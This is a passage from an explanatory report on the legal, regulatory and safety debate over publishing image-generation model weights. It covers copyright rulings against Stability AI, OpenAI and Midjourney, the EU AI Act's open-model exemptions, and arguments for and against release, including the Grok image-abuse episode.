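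Getty Images, a picture agency, brought that question before the High Court in London in its case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an infringing article by making Stable Diffusion available there. In November 2025 the court rejected this argument because it found that the weights do not store the photographs. It found only limited trade mark infringement, because Getty watermarks appeared in some pictures from early versions. Getty later got permission to appeal.

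A week after that judgment, a Munich court took a different view in a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that a language model which can reproduce song lyrics contains copies of them. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. But image models can also memorise training pictures, so a firm that publishes weights in Europe cannot rely on the London decision alone.

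In the United States, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023. In August 2024 a federal judge in California let their main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that Stability AI encourages infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. That claim bears directly on the decision to release weights, but the court has only allowed the artists to try to prove it.

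A firm that keeps its weights private can still be sued. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. If Midjourney loses, it can block prompts for particular characters or retrain its model, and the change applies to all its customers at once. Stability AI, which has released its weights, can pay damages and change its next model, but it can't change the copies that people already have.

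### European rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on the makers of some open models. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine firms that break these rules. Makers of models with public weights and a free, open licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the summary.

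Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not count as free and open. The small FLUX.2 klein model, released under Apache 2.0, could therefore qualify for the exemption, but Ideogram 4.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1 could not. The guidelines also treat an image generator as a general-purpose model if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations. Z-Image's training probably used several times that many, but far fewer than the $10^{25}$ at which the presumption of systemic risk starts.

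The exemption saves paperwork, so a firm is unlikely to give up licence income to get it. Regulators would also find it hard to score a firm's openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) represents openness as a single number between 0 and 1, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard to apply to image models. Ideogram publishes its main model but requires businesses to pay to use it. Black Forest Labs gives one small model away completely but keeps its best one back, so which firm is more open depends on whether the user is a researcher or a business.

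Forcing firms to open their models could also backfire. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a developer that expects to keep its customers charges a low fee at first. If a rule requires full disclosure, customers can leave easily, so the developer charges more in the first period and fewer people adapt its model then. The AI Act requires far less than full disclosure, which Xu and colleagues use as a benchmark. They also find that the problem can disappear when customers can take their experience to another model, as people who make LoRAs largely can.

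### The reply from supporters of release

Closed services have caused serious harm too. In January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the closed chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised versions of photographs of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days. Two years earlier, users made sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift with a Microsoft tool. A closed service with weak safeguards can reach far more people in a week than a LoRA that each user has to download and set up.

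In both cases, though, the owner could and did tighten the service. The Grok episode is good evidence that private weights do not guarantee safety, but it does little to show that publishing weights is harmless. It suggests that while the owner still controls the model, the choice of safeguards can matter as much as how the model is released.

Supporters also argue that outsiders make models safer by examining them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed an open letter in summer 2026 because it agreed that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety", according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from July 2026, argues more broadly that open models spread competition and give people control over technology they depend on, as open-source software did. Nvidia profits if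 readers accept this argument, though it may still be right.

Africa and colleagues, working for the UK AI Security Institute, could build a tool that detects abusive LoRAs from their weights because people had published both the LoRAs and the base models. The abusive LoRAs also existed only because people had access to the base models, so the example supports arguments both for and against releasing weights.

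Publishing a model's weights allows only a partial audit. According to its *FLUX* page, the European Open Source AI Index found no list of training data for FLUX.2 dev, and users must accept a non-commercial licence before downloading the model. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves and study its internal workings, but they cannot check whose photographs it was trained on, which is what an artist or picture agency would want to know.

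Private use is the more solid benefit. A large company that cannot send its pictures to an outside server can buy private weights under contract. A small clinic or a person working alone can usually get the same protection only from a model they can download.
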